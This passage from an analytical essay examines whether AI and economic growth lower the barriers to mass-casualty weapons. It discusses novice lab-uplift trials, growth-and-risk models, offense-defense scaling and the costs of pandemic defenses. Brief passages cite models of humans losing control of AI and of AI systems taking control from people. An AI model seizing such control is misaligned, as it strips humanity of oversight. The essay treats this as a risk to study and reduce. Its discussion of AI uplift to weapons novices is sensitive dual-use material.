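The models in Active Site's trial are now well over a year old. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so a study of this kind will usually be out of date when it appears. One of the researchers who ran the trial writes in METR's account that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. The researcher also warns that such trials may underestimate what AI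 can do in real life, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. In this trial, 40 percent of participants never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

A reanalysis published last month, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice explains part of the weak result. The reanalysis covers the AI group's notebooks and chats for one task, which began with a choice of materials that a good model should be able to make. Of the 60 people who requested materials, only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked. The original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41 percent. The original count put it at 21 percent, which made hands-on skill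 seem to be the main obstacle.

If all 60 had received the right advice and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. The task is also only one of those in the workflow. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial could show a larger effect.

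Automation might also remove some of the need for hands-on human work. In tests for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology and programming, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. An OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to complete a common biological procedure. But a whole project, where someone has to notice and fix unexpected problems, is much harder than one routine procedure in a well-equipped laboratory.

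AI companies have had to make decisions before such evidence was available. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. These tests are often limited. The AI company Reflection ran a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial measured neither laboratory skill nor access to equipment, and that the results were not statistically significant. Trials in real laboratories with more capable models are at an early stage.

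In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would become twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as successful in the lab. The risk might rise less than skill because novices account for only part of it, or because other barriers would still stop many of them.

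### Could AI supply the management too?

The trials tested people working alone, so they give no evidence on management, and poor management stopped several of the best-funded programs. In principle, AI could help by planning work, tracking supplies and spotting delays, as a competent manager does. It could also reduce the number of people who need managing. The scientists Hymans studied worked badly when a ruler interfered because they became demoralized, and AI workers would not have that problem.

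A leader who overrules good scientists can also overrule an AI adviser. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders made its worst decisions themselves, and they had often ignored or silenced anyone who disagreed, so an AI adviser would have helped them only as far as they were willing to take its advice. A group with sensible leaders could gain more, though such groups are also less likely to want mass destruction.

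AI could make the most difference by easing the conflict between secrecy and skill that Aum faced. The cult's leaders lacked expertise partly because recruiting more specialists would have spread the secret. With a capable AI system, a handful of people could get expert advice on every part of a project without telling anyone else. The AI's provider might still notice, unless the group ran the system on its own computers.

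### Programs that lack expertise and programs that lack materials

A simple model shows why AI would do more for programs that lack expertise than for those that lack materials, as *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues. Suppose that a program has to get past all four barriers and that they are independent. If *m*, *s*, *o* and *h* are its chances of obtaining the materials, having the skill, managing the work and staying hidden, then:

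chance of success = *m* × *s* × *o* × *h*

The table applies this to two imaginary programs that start with the same overall chance of success. AI then raises each program's chance of having enough skill to 80 percent.

| | Program short of expertise | Program short of materials |
|---|---|---|
| Materials, *m* | 80% | 2% |
| Skill before AI, *s* | 2% | 80% |
| Management, *o* | 50% | 50% |
| Staying hidden, *h* | 50% | 50% |
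| Chance of success before AI | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Chance of success after AI | 16% | 0.4% |

The program short of expertise becomes 40 times as likely to succeed, while the other gains nothing. More money has the reverse effect if it buys materials. The numbers are invented, and real barriers are not independent, as Aum's secrecy shows. Still, the model explains how AI could greatly affect one kind of program and barely affect another that looks equally difficult today.

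The claim is weaker when used to sort real programs into these groups. *AI and Cheap Weapons* puts Aum in the first group, arguing that the cult failed because it did not understand its weapons and that technical help would have made those weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. Danzig's findings support the first argument, but they also point to bad judgment, secrecy and police pressure, which better technical advice would not have removed. Lethality could have risen by many orders of magnitude only if all those other barriers had also been overcome.

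Better engineering can shrink the plant that a nuclear program needs, although the post assumes that the program's physical requirements are fixed. Ord describes a way of producing fissile material that the wartime programs tried and abandoned. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work with relatively minor changes, and it became about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. A capable AI might therefore lower the material barrier too, but it would have to find improvements that generations of well-paid engineers have missed, and the builder would still need uranium and a place to process it.

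Economic growth affects programs that lack expertise only indirectly. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, private groups can already afford the equipment for some of these programs, so cost is not what limits those groups, and growth alone would not bring them closer to a weapon. If AI supplied the missing expertise, a different barrier would become the limiting one. If that barrier were money, growth would start to matter, and the second premise could become true of programs for which it has so far been false.

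## Whether richer societies buy more safety

Economic growth enriches the few people who might want mass destruction, but also the many who want to survive. If societies spend enough of their new wealth on safety, the risk of catastrophe could fall even as more actors become able to cause one. The fourth premise of the cost argument, that defense will not keep up, would then be false. Several economic models support this possibility, but they mostly assume that somebody sets safety spending well for the whole world.

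### Why survival becomes worth more

The idea that richer societies buy more safety comes from research on health spending. In 2007 the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones showed that as people get richer, they come to value living longer more than consuming more on any given day. In 2016 Jones showed that a society with such preferences might choose slower consumption growth than it could achieve, to spend more on saving lives. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner applied the idea to catastrophes that could end civilization.

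These models use a standard formula for the welfare a person gets from consuming an amount *c* in a year:

*u*(*c*) = *B* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The constant *B* reflects the value of being alive, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The formula implies that a year of life is worth this many times a year's consumption:

*B* × *c*^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

If γ is greater than 1, this multiple keeps rising as people get richer, so they will give up an ever larger share of their consumption to stay alive. If γ is less than 1, both the multiple and the share level off.

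*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a later paper with the same title, uses 1.5 as a central estimate of γ and cites an estimate that a year of life in the United States was worth about five times a year's consumption in 2019. With these values, a person would give up about 5 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing that year of life. A person ten times richer would give up about 17 percent, which is 36 times as much in absolute terms.

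Rich countries seem to be spending more on safety. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy notes that a rising share of research and of total spending goes to health. The cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations has also risen sharply since 1970. But most health spending benefits the people who pay for it, whereas preventing a global catastrophe benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this estimate is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much spending that also serves other purposes.

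Other economists have studied disasters that destroy a fixed fraction of everyone's consumption. With the standard formula, people will pay the same share of their income to avoid such a loss no matter how rich they are. The case for rising safety spending therefore applies to weapons that kill people and much less to those that mainly damage the economy.

### The hazard equation

In Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate depends on the world's total consumption *C* and its total production of safety goods *H*, which include laboratory protection and better locks on nuclear weapons:

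hazard rate = *k* × *C*^*e* × *H*^(−*b*)

The exponent *e* measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, *b* measures how strongly safety goods lower it, and *k* is a constant. If *e* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, a tenfold rise in consumption multiplies the risk by 10. Safety goods have to increase 100-fold to cancel this, because the square root of 100 is 10.

The table starts with safety goods equal to 1 percent of consumption and shows how many the world would need to keep the hazard rate constant.

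| Consumption | Safety goods needed | Safety goods relative to consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000% |

If the world instead kept safety at 1 percent of consumption, each tenfold rise in both would roughly triple the hazard rate. Better safety technology would let each worker produce more safety goods, so the last row would not require ten times as many workers in safety as in everything else. Still, in cases like this one, almost everyone in the model eventually works in safety.

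Any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe almost certain in the long run. A risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years, and to near certainty over 10,000. Civilization can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

Aschenbrenner finds three possible outcomes. If *e* is smaller than *b*, risk falls even when the share spent on safety stays the same. If *e* is somewhat larger than *b*, risk first rises because people are too poor to give up much for safety. It later falls as they become willing to pay. This rise and fall is called the *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar pattern that some economists find in pollution. If *e* is much larger than *b* and research gets harder quickly, nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

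Nobody has measured *e* or *b*, and they may not be constant. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique written in consultation with Trammell, says the model should change readers' views only a little, because equally reasonable assumptions can reverse its main results. According to the critique, a few more limited conclusions are robust. One is that a simple model can produce a temporary period of high risk without many assumptions about particular technologies. Another is that richer people have reason to spend more on protecting their future. This second conclusion is about what a society would ideally spend, and actual spending could be far lower.

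### Existing dangers and new experiments

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish two kinds of risk. *State risk* comes from technology that already exists, such as nuclear arsenals, and accumulates as long as the world stays in that state. *Transition risk* comes from developing new technology, which Bostrom compares to drawing balls from an urn.

Faster progress can reduce state risk, the risk that accumulates while dangerous conditions last, by shortening that period. Suppose the world faces a 0.2 percent annual risk for 200 years, after which technology makes it safe. The risk adds up to 0.002 × 200 = 0.4, so the probability of survival is exp(−0.4), or 67 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 100 years and the probability of survival would be 82 percent. If progress stopped halfway, the annual risk would continue indefinitely and catastrophe would eventually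 be almost certain.

The example assumes that more advanced technology is eventually safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is inevitable however fast it advances, so faster progress cannot reduce the chance of long-run survival. Faster progress could still bring the catastrophe forward by centuries, which matters a great deal to anyone who cares about the people who would have lived in that time.

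Their next model adds a planner who decides how much of the world's potential consumption to give up for safety. In a simulation starting in 1949, potential consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and the hazard rate reaches about 0.1 percent a year by 2024. The hazard rate keeps rising until about 2050, when the planner starts to spend on safety. The probability of long-run survival from 2024 is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points.

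Risk also falls slowly after the peak. The model's formulas imply that the hazard rate eventually declines by about 0.4 percent a year, so it would take more than 170 years to halve. Consumption would grow by 0.8 percent a year, although the economy could support 2 percent. With growth of 30 percent a year, the hazard rate would halve in about 13 years if the planner and safety measures could respond that quickly.

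The effect of speed on transition risk depends on whether experiments become more dangerous when more of them happen at once. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, doubling the speed doubles the annual risk but halves how long it lasts, so the total stays the same. If doubling the speed quadruples the annual risk, the total doubles.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, combine these effects. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high." They revised the paper again in January 2026. A simplified calculation shows why the best rate is positive. Let *S* and *T* be the total state risk and transition risk at today's speed of progress, and let *v* be the speed as a multiple of today's. If doubling the speed halves the total state risk and doubles the total transition risk, then:

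total risk = *S*/*v* + *T* × *v*

This is smallest when *v* equals the square root of *S*/*T*. The safest speed is twice today's if state risk is four times transition risk, and half today's if state risk is a quarter of transition risk. The safest speed falls to zero only if existing technology poses no risk.

*Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes the revised paper at length but draws a much broader lesson, telling executives that they can outrun risk but cannot wait it out. According to a passage it quotes, transition risk can limit the safest growth rate. That rate may be positive but lower than the current one, so the result rules out permanent stagnation without showing that the world should speed up.

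The amount of today's risk that would remain if progress stopped is therefore crucial. A commenter on leopold's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner's forum post announcing the first draft, guessed that a halt to growth would reduce the chance of human-caused catastrophe within a century from Ord's estimate of about 19 percent to between 0.3 and 4 percent. Trammell replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technology that does not exist yet. If the present risk were 1 percent per century, a halt might reduce it only to 0.8 percent, because nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate would remain.

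Trammell and the commenter can both be right, because Trammell is describing the risk now and the commenter is describing the risk over the coming century. For state-scale weapons, the coming century matters more. A program that only governments can afford today adds little to the present risk from small groups, but growth could let them afford it within decades. The risk would then come from growth itself, and a temporary delay would help if societies used the time to prepare.

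### When growth makes things worse

The optimistic result fails if γ is 1 or less, because the planner then never values survival enough to keep total risk finite. It also fails if technology raises risk faster than sacrifices can lower it, because survival would eventually require giving up nearly all consumption.

The basic model also assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up by the same proportion, including institutions and safety measures. This condition is especially relevant to AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. After *t* years, they have cut the risk from any given technology to 1/(1 + *t*)² of its starting level. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + *t*), the hazard rate after 99 years is a thousandth of its starting level, and long-run survival is possible. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5,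 the hazard rate after 99 years is still a tenth of its starting level, and it falls so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain.

AI could cause such an imbalance by making designs and equipment cheaper while laws, inspections and international agreements take as long as ever. It could also cause the opposite imbalance if defenders used it well first, though they would still need time to put new defenses in place.

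A slowdown can also be uneven. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path up to a year late. In the main scenario, the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. The scenario concerns uncontrolled AI rather than weapons, but it shows how a delay can reduce risk when people use it to learn, which a uniform slowdown would not let them do.

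### Rivals without a planner

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. Shulman thinks such failures are most of the problem. In a criticism that another reader quotes under Aschenbrenner's post, he says a planner who weighed consumption against danger for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear war, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. States build them because they fear conquest, and getting richer does not remove that fear. The United States still keeps its arsenal, though it is many times richer than in 1945.

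*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this kind of rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The multiplier ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. If safety work slows capability, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both countries end up with less safety than would be best for the world. Wealth does not appear in the formula, so two rivals that each became ten times richer would still have the same reason to race.

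Shulman's objection may be too pessimistic, because people in a rich country have more to lose. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026) finds that if racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop, though they often take more risk than would be best for everyone. Trust between them helps, as does a large lead, since the leader can then be careful and still win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that growth could ease conflicts over scarce resources and that AI could help monitor arms control agreements. Neither paper removes Shulman's objection, but they suggest that wealth may reduce the danger from rivalry if the rivals mainly want prosperity, and much less if they mainly want survival or dominance.

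A weaker form of the problem arises even without hostility. Safety from a global catastrophe is a *public good*, which people benefit from whether or not they pay for it. Suppose spending $1 on prevention gives the world $10 worth of safety. A country that receives 4 percent of the benefit gains only 40 cents, so it has no selfish reason to spend the dollar. Future generations would also benefit but cannot contribute.

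According to a reply in the comments on *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, neglect of the future matters more than neglect of other countries. If the United States cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, its willingness to pay for safety might rise about tenfold, while caring fully about future generations could raise it by many orders of magnitude. Shulman answers that people who care a lot about the distant future may also fight harder to control it. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared permanent totalitarian rule.

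*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that governments spend less on preventing catastrophes than even their current citizens' interests would justify. It relies on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to other policies. Governments could therefore improve a great deal without first becoming altruistic.

If the planner in the simulation above counted only a tenth of the true benefit of safety, spending on safety would start about 80 years later, in the 2130s. By then the hazard rate would be about 0.9 percent a year, five times its peak in the original simulation. The probability of long-run survival would fall from 65 percent to about 10 percent. Risk would still follow a Kuznets curve, but most possible futures would end in catastrophe before risk fell, so the shape of the curve is a poor guide to whether growth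 is safe.

### Consumption or knowledge

Thorstad accepts that the Kuznets curve may be the best argument for expecting risk to fall. But according to *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Aschenbrenner's model attributes risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Reducing consumption would not remove a society's knowledge of how to build weapons.

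One defense, from a commenter on Aschenbrenner's post, is that knowledge becomes dangerous only when people use it. Understanding synthetic biology harms nobody, for example, but many laboratories producing new organisms might. The commenter admits that for some kinds of AI, knowing how to build a single system could be enough to cause harm.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model, risk depends directly on the level of technology, and they believe this answers Thorstad. It answers the narrow objection, since a Kuznets curve can appear even when every advance makes the world more dangerous. But the model still assumes that giving up enough consumption, through bans or spending on protection, can reduce the risk from any technology. That is plausible for a weapon that needs a large plant, which governments can ban and pay inspectors to look for, but less so for one that a few people could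 build from common equipment with published instructions.

### Two estimates of the trade-off

Clancy compares the benefits of science with the biological risks it may create. In his preferred estimate, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He also considers the possibility that, after some future date, more governments, groups and individuals will be able to engineer deadly viruses, and the annual risk will jump. Faster science brings better health and higher incomes sooner but also brings that date closer.

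In the model, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15 percent of people each year and cannot end civilization. That is about 12 million deaths a year at today's population, so the result does not require the risk to be small.

Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with strong records in short-term forecasting, and half were subject experts. They estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

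| By the end of | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |

Both groups' forecasts imply expected deaths well below the break-even point. They disagree much more about extinction. Clancy calculates that the experts' annual risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. If the experts are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, one version of the model implies that the world should not speed up science. With the superforecasters' numbers, the future would have to be worth vastly more to justify the same caution. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters.

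The experts' forecasts also imply that the risk of a large engineered pandemic will peak and then decline, from about 0.35 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 to 0.05 percent a year over the following half-century. This is consistent with a Kuznets curve, but their forecasts for natural pandemics also fall after 2050, so the experts may simply expect better medicine. In the superforecasters' forecasts, the annual risk hardly declines. The tournament took place in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI, which Clancy warns could help people without specialist skills.

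In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study a different danger, AI systems that take control from people. They ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to avoid it, and find that even a low probability of extinction justifies very large spending on AI safety. If the risk cannot fall to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all, despite the extra growth.

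The earlier welfare formula helps explain this caution. With γ at 1.5 and a year of life worth five times a year's consumption, unlimited wealth would raise a person's welfare by only 40 percent, because extra consumption quickly loses its value. A planner with these preferences would refuse unlimited wealth if it came with more than a 29 percent chance of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner's result weakens if welfare can grow without limit, though their planner would still pay a remarkable amount for safety.

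Growiec and Prettner's finding supports the claim that richer societies *should* buy more safety, but they describe current investment in AI safety as alarmingly low, which counts against the claim that richer societies already do. They deliberately leave out accidents and misuse by malicious people, so their estimates do not measure the danger from cheaper weapons programs.

### A growing number of capable actors

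None of these models has a variable for the number of capable actors. Clancy's comes closest, because its jump in risk represents the moment when many more people gain a dangerous ability. But the jump happens only once, and its size comes from the forecasts, so it does not grow as the technology gets cheaper.

The hazard equation can roughly represent the spread of capability. If everyone's wealth rises in proportion, the number of people on the Forbes list who can afford a program grows approximately as wealth to the power 1.2. While the total risk is small, the hazard rate is nearly proportional to that number, which corresponds to an *e* of 1.2. With *b* at 0.5, a tenfold rise in wealth would require about 250 times as many safety goods to keep the risk constant.

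The comparison leaves out how people's motives vary. In the economic models, risk falls because people value their lives more as they get richer. That reasoning does not apply to the apocalyptic residual, for whom greater wealth may only mean a larger budget. Prosperity might make such people rarer, but the remaining risk would come from those it failed to change, and everyone else would have to pay to stop them.

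A tenfold rise in everyone's wealth would produce about 16 times as many capable actors. If governments kept spending the same share of output on safety, their spending would rise tenfold, but spending per capable actor would fall by about 37 percent. If safety spending instead rose 36-fold, as in the earlier example of what people would pay to avoid death, spending per capable actor would be 2.3 times as high. In this illustration, keeping up would require safety's share of output to rise by at least 60 percent, and by more if each additional actor is harder to find or stop than the last.

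## How attack and defense respond to more spending

In that calculation, every dollar of safety spending has the same value, which is rarely true of defenses. A fence with one panel missing keeps out almost nobody, so adding the last panel does more than adding all the others. And a defense that works against one attacker often works against a thousand, in which case spending per attacker hardly matters. Whether growth favors attackers or defenders therefore depends on how much each side gains from an extra dollar at different levels of spending.

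### When both sides get richer

The *offense-defense balance* is how effective spending on attack is relative to spending on defense, for a given kind of attack. Many scholars treat it as a fixed number. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, for example, calls the balance 3:1 if a country has to spend $3 million to defeat an opponent that has spent $1 million on defense. This implies that $6 million would defeat $2 million, so growth that raised both countries' spending in the same proportion would not affect which side wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that such growth could have a large effect.

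They let *A* be the attacker's investment and *D* the defender's. A function *F*(*A*, *D*) gives the degree of success the attacker can expect, such as the amount of territory captured. For any chosen level of success, they define:

ratio for success = *D* / (the smallest *A* that achieves it)

A higher ratio means an easier attack, so growth on both sides helps the attacker if the ratio rises as the defender spends more, and helps the defender if it falls.

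A border wall shows why the ratio can change. Suppose that a border is 100 kilometers long and a wall costs $1 million per kilometer. An attacker needs $5 million to get through an open stretch but $50 million to break through the wall. (The figures are invented.)

| Defender spends | Wall built | Cheapest successful attack | Ratio for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 20 km | $5 million | 4 |
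| $50 million | 50 km | $5 million | 10 |
| $90 million | 90 km | $5 million | 18 |
| $100 million | 100 km | $50 million | 2 |

The first 90 kilometers of a 100-kilometer wall give no protection, because the attacker can use the gap. Closing the gap makes an attack ten times as expensive. An attacker with $5 million can therefore defeat a defender with $50 million. If both budgets double, the defender can finish the wall, and the attacker's $10 million is far too little to break through it.

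France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but not along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany planned its 1940 invasion to take advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

### Gaps and saturation

Two simple models show the same pattern in more detail. In the first, an army can invade at any of ten points along a front. One unit of force is the most troops that can usefully fight at one point. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points.

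In the software model, a program contains ten flaws, and both sides search for them independently. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can exploit only the flaws the defender has missed, known as *zero-days*. If each side puts in enough effort to find *x* of the ten flaws, the attacker can expect to have *x* × (10 − *x*)/10 zero-days.

| Effort on each side | Force that breaks through | Zero-days the attacker has |
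|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When attacker and defender increase their investments equally, the increase can favor the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. At first, more resources help the attacker find places the defender has left weak, which they call gap exploitation. Later, the defender has enough to cover every place, which they call defensive saturation.

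The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold. First, a fully defended point withstands attack. Second, the defender can fully defend every point if it spends enough. Third, if the defender spends less than that, the attacker can find a weak point. Fourth, an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole. The second condition, defensive saturation, is usually the hardest to meet. In software, for example, the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

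Drone swarms may follow the pattern too, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain. A defending drone can hover near a target, coordinate with others and stop several attackers in turn, so a large enough defending swarm might fill the air around the target. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an attacking swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. One would expect this early on if the pattern holds, but it is equally compatible with a permanent advantage for the attacker.

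Economic growth affects the balance by changing how much both sides invest. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), an essay by the same two researchers, argues that such changes in quantity are easier to forecast than the effects of new kinds of weapons. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had made defense much easier. A forecast based on scaling can fail in the same way, because the growth that pays for more of today's weapons will also pay for research into new ones.

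### Missiles

Missile defense probably does not follow this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires *D* interceptors at *A* incoming missiles and divides them evenly. If each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its missile, and a missile that gets through has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship, then:

expected hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If both sides double their missiles, *D*/*A* stays the same and the expected number of hits doubles. The defender could prevent this only by surrounding the ship with densely packed interceptors, which would get in each other's way and endanger the defender's own side.

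The table assumes that each interceptor works 90 percent of the time and that every missile it fails to stop hits its target.

| Incoming missiles | Expected hits with one interceptor per missile | Interceptors needed to bring expected hits down to one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

A defender needs one interceptor per missile against a small attack but four per missile against a very large one. Even one nuclear warhead that hits could destroy a city.

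The Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, attempted what the bottom row describes. It aimed to make nuclear arsenals obsolete by intercepting nuclear missiles, at a time when the Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 long-range warheads. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), an impermeable defense proved infeasible despite a large investment, and offense remained dominant. This is strong evidence that spending alone cannot protect a rich state from another great power's missiles.

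It is weaker evidence about the new actors in the cost argument, who would start with a few missiles at most. By the same formula, 40 interceptors facing ten missiles would reduce the expected number of hits to 0.001. That is too optimistic, because the formula treats interceptor failures as independent, and a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all. Still, a rich country has a much better chance against a poor state's first ten missiles than against a superpower's ten thousand. A group without a territory might not use missiles at all.

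Successful missile defense would also be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a nuclear power with a truly effective shield could attack without fearing retaliation. A leading power that expected its rivals to build shields might therefore feel pressure to strike before it lost its advantage.

### Pandemics

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have a significant advantage in biology. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can do enormous harm. Treatments take so long to develop that the damage may come first, and many viruses still have no cure.

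This argument is strongest for medicines, which scientists usually cannot develop until they know the pathogen. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend defenses that governments can prepare without knowing which pathogen will appear: installing far-UVC light indoors, stockpiling advanced protective equipment, and building systems to identify and track new pathogens.

Far-UVC is a band of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air and seems to do people far less harm than conventional germicidal ultraviolet. In a 2022 test described in Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, it reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4 percent in a room-sized chamber while staying within safety limits for exposure. Ordinary ventilation would need to replace the room's air 184 times an hour to do as well. American health authorities recommend at least five air changes an hour in workplaces, and hospital operating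 rooms need only 20.

However, a test chamber is much simpler than a school or a train. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, which presents research by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, calls germicidal light promising but finds its safety, cost and real-world effectiveness uncertain. It recommends studying the safety of several wavelengths instead of betting on far-UVC alone.

Unlike a border wall, these defenses can work without covering everyone. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. If defenses block half of these infections, each case still leads to 1.5 more, and one case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round. If they block 70 percent, each case leads to only 0.9 more and the outbreak dies out. A moderate increase in protection can therefore end an outbreak that would otherwise keep growing. But the threshold depends on the pathogen, and if each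 case would otherwise infect ten people, defenses have to block more than 90 percent of infections.

Of these defenses, protective equipment has the cost that is easiest to estimate. *The Four Pillars*, a proposal for countering catastrophic biological threats, favors *elastomeric respirators*, reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters, as the best compromise between protection and price. They cost about $20 to $80 each, while a full hazmat suit with its own air supply costs $2,000 to $10,000. One respirator for each of the world's 8.25 billion people would cost $165 billion to $660 billion. Even the higher figure is less than American companies now spend on data centers in a year. Respirators can be stored for about 20 years, so the annual cost would be much lower.

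The cost of far-UVC is less certain. Lamps sell for about $500 to $2,500, and nobody knows how many the world would need. *Estimating the costs of pandemic proofing the EU* covers shops, stations, schools, offices and hospitals, but it uses an AI model's cost estimate because there was no time to count the buildings. As a rougher illustration, one lamp for every five people worldwide would cost $0.8 trillion to $4.1 trillion before installation and electricity. As a check, estimates for improving the air in American buildings by various methods range from $120 billion to $420 billion. The same share of world output would be about $0.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

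MacAskill and Moorhouse give no cost for detecting pathogens, so the $10 billion a year in the table is an assumption. The table uses a figure of about $120 trillion a year for world output.

| Defense | Cost | Share of one year's world output |
|---|---|---|
| A respirator for every person | $165–660 billion, once | 0.14–0.55% |
| One far-UVC lamp for every five people | $0.8–4.1 trillion, once | 0.7–3.4% |
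| Pathogen detection | $10 billion a year | 0.01% |

If governments spread these purchases over ten years, the highest total would be about 0.4 percent of world output a year. Lamps wear out and masks need new filters, so the full cost would be higher, but probably still affordable. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who has directed biosecurity grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that some defenses could be "surprisingly affordable", at least to buy time for more expensive ones. Lamps would also reduce ordinary flu, so people have a reason to buy them even if there is never an attack.

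Attackers have an advantage in biology partly because states have relied on finding a cure after each new pathogen appears, which gives the attacker a long head start. Equipment that protects the air people breathe works against many pathogens. These costs cover only defense against airborne disease, and masks don't protect people who take them off to eat with an infected relative.

### Software

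Saturation looks most achievable in theory for software, since a fixed program contains a finite number of flaws, but many organizations do not install even free patches. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them *trailing-edge organizations*. They run old software, employ few security staff and tend to invest only after a successful attack. Global cybersecurity spending was expected to reach $213 billion in 2025, but it was spread very unevenly. A British government survey found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

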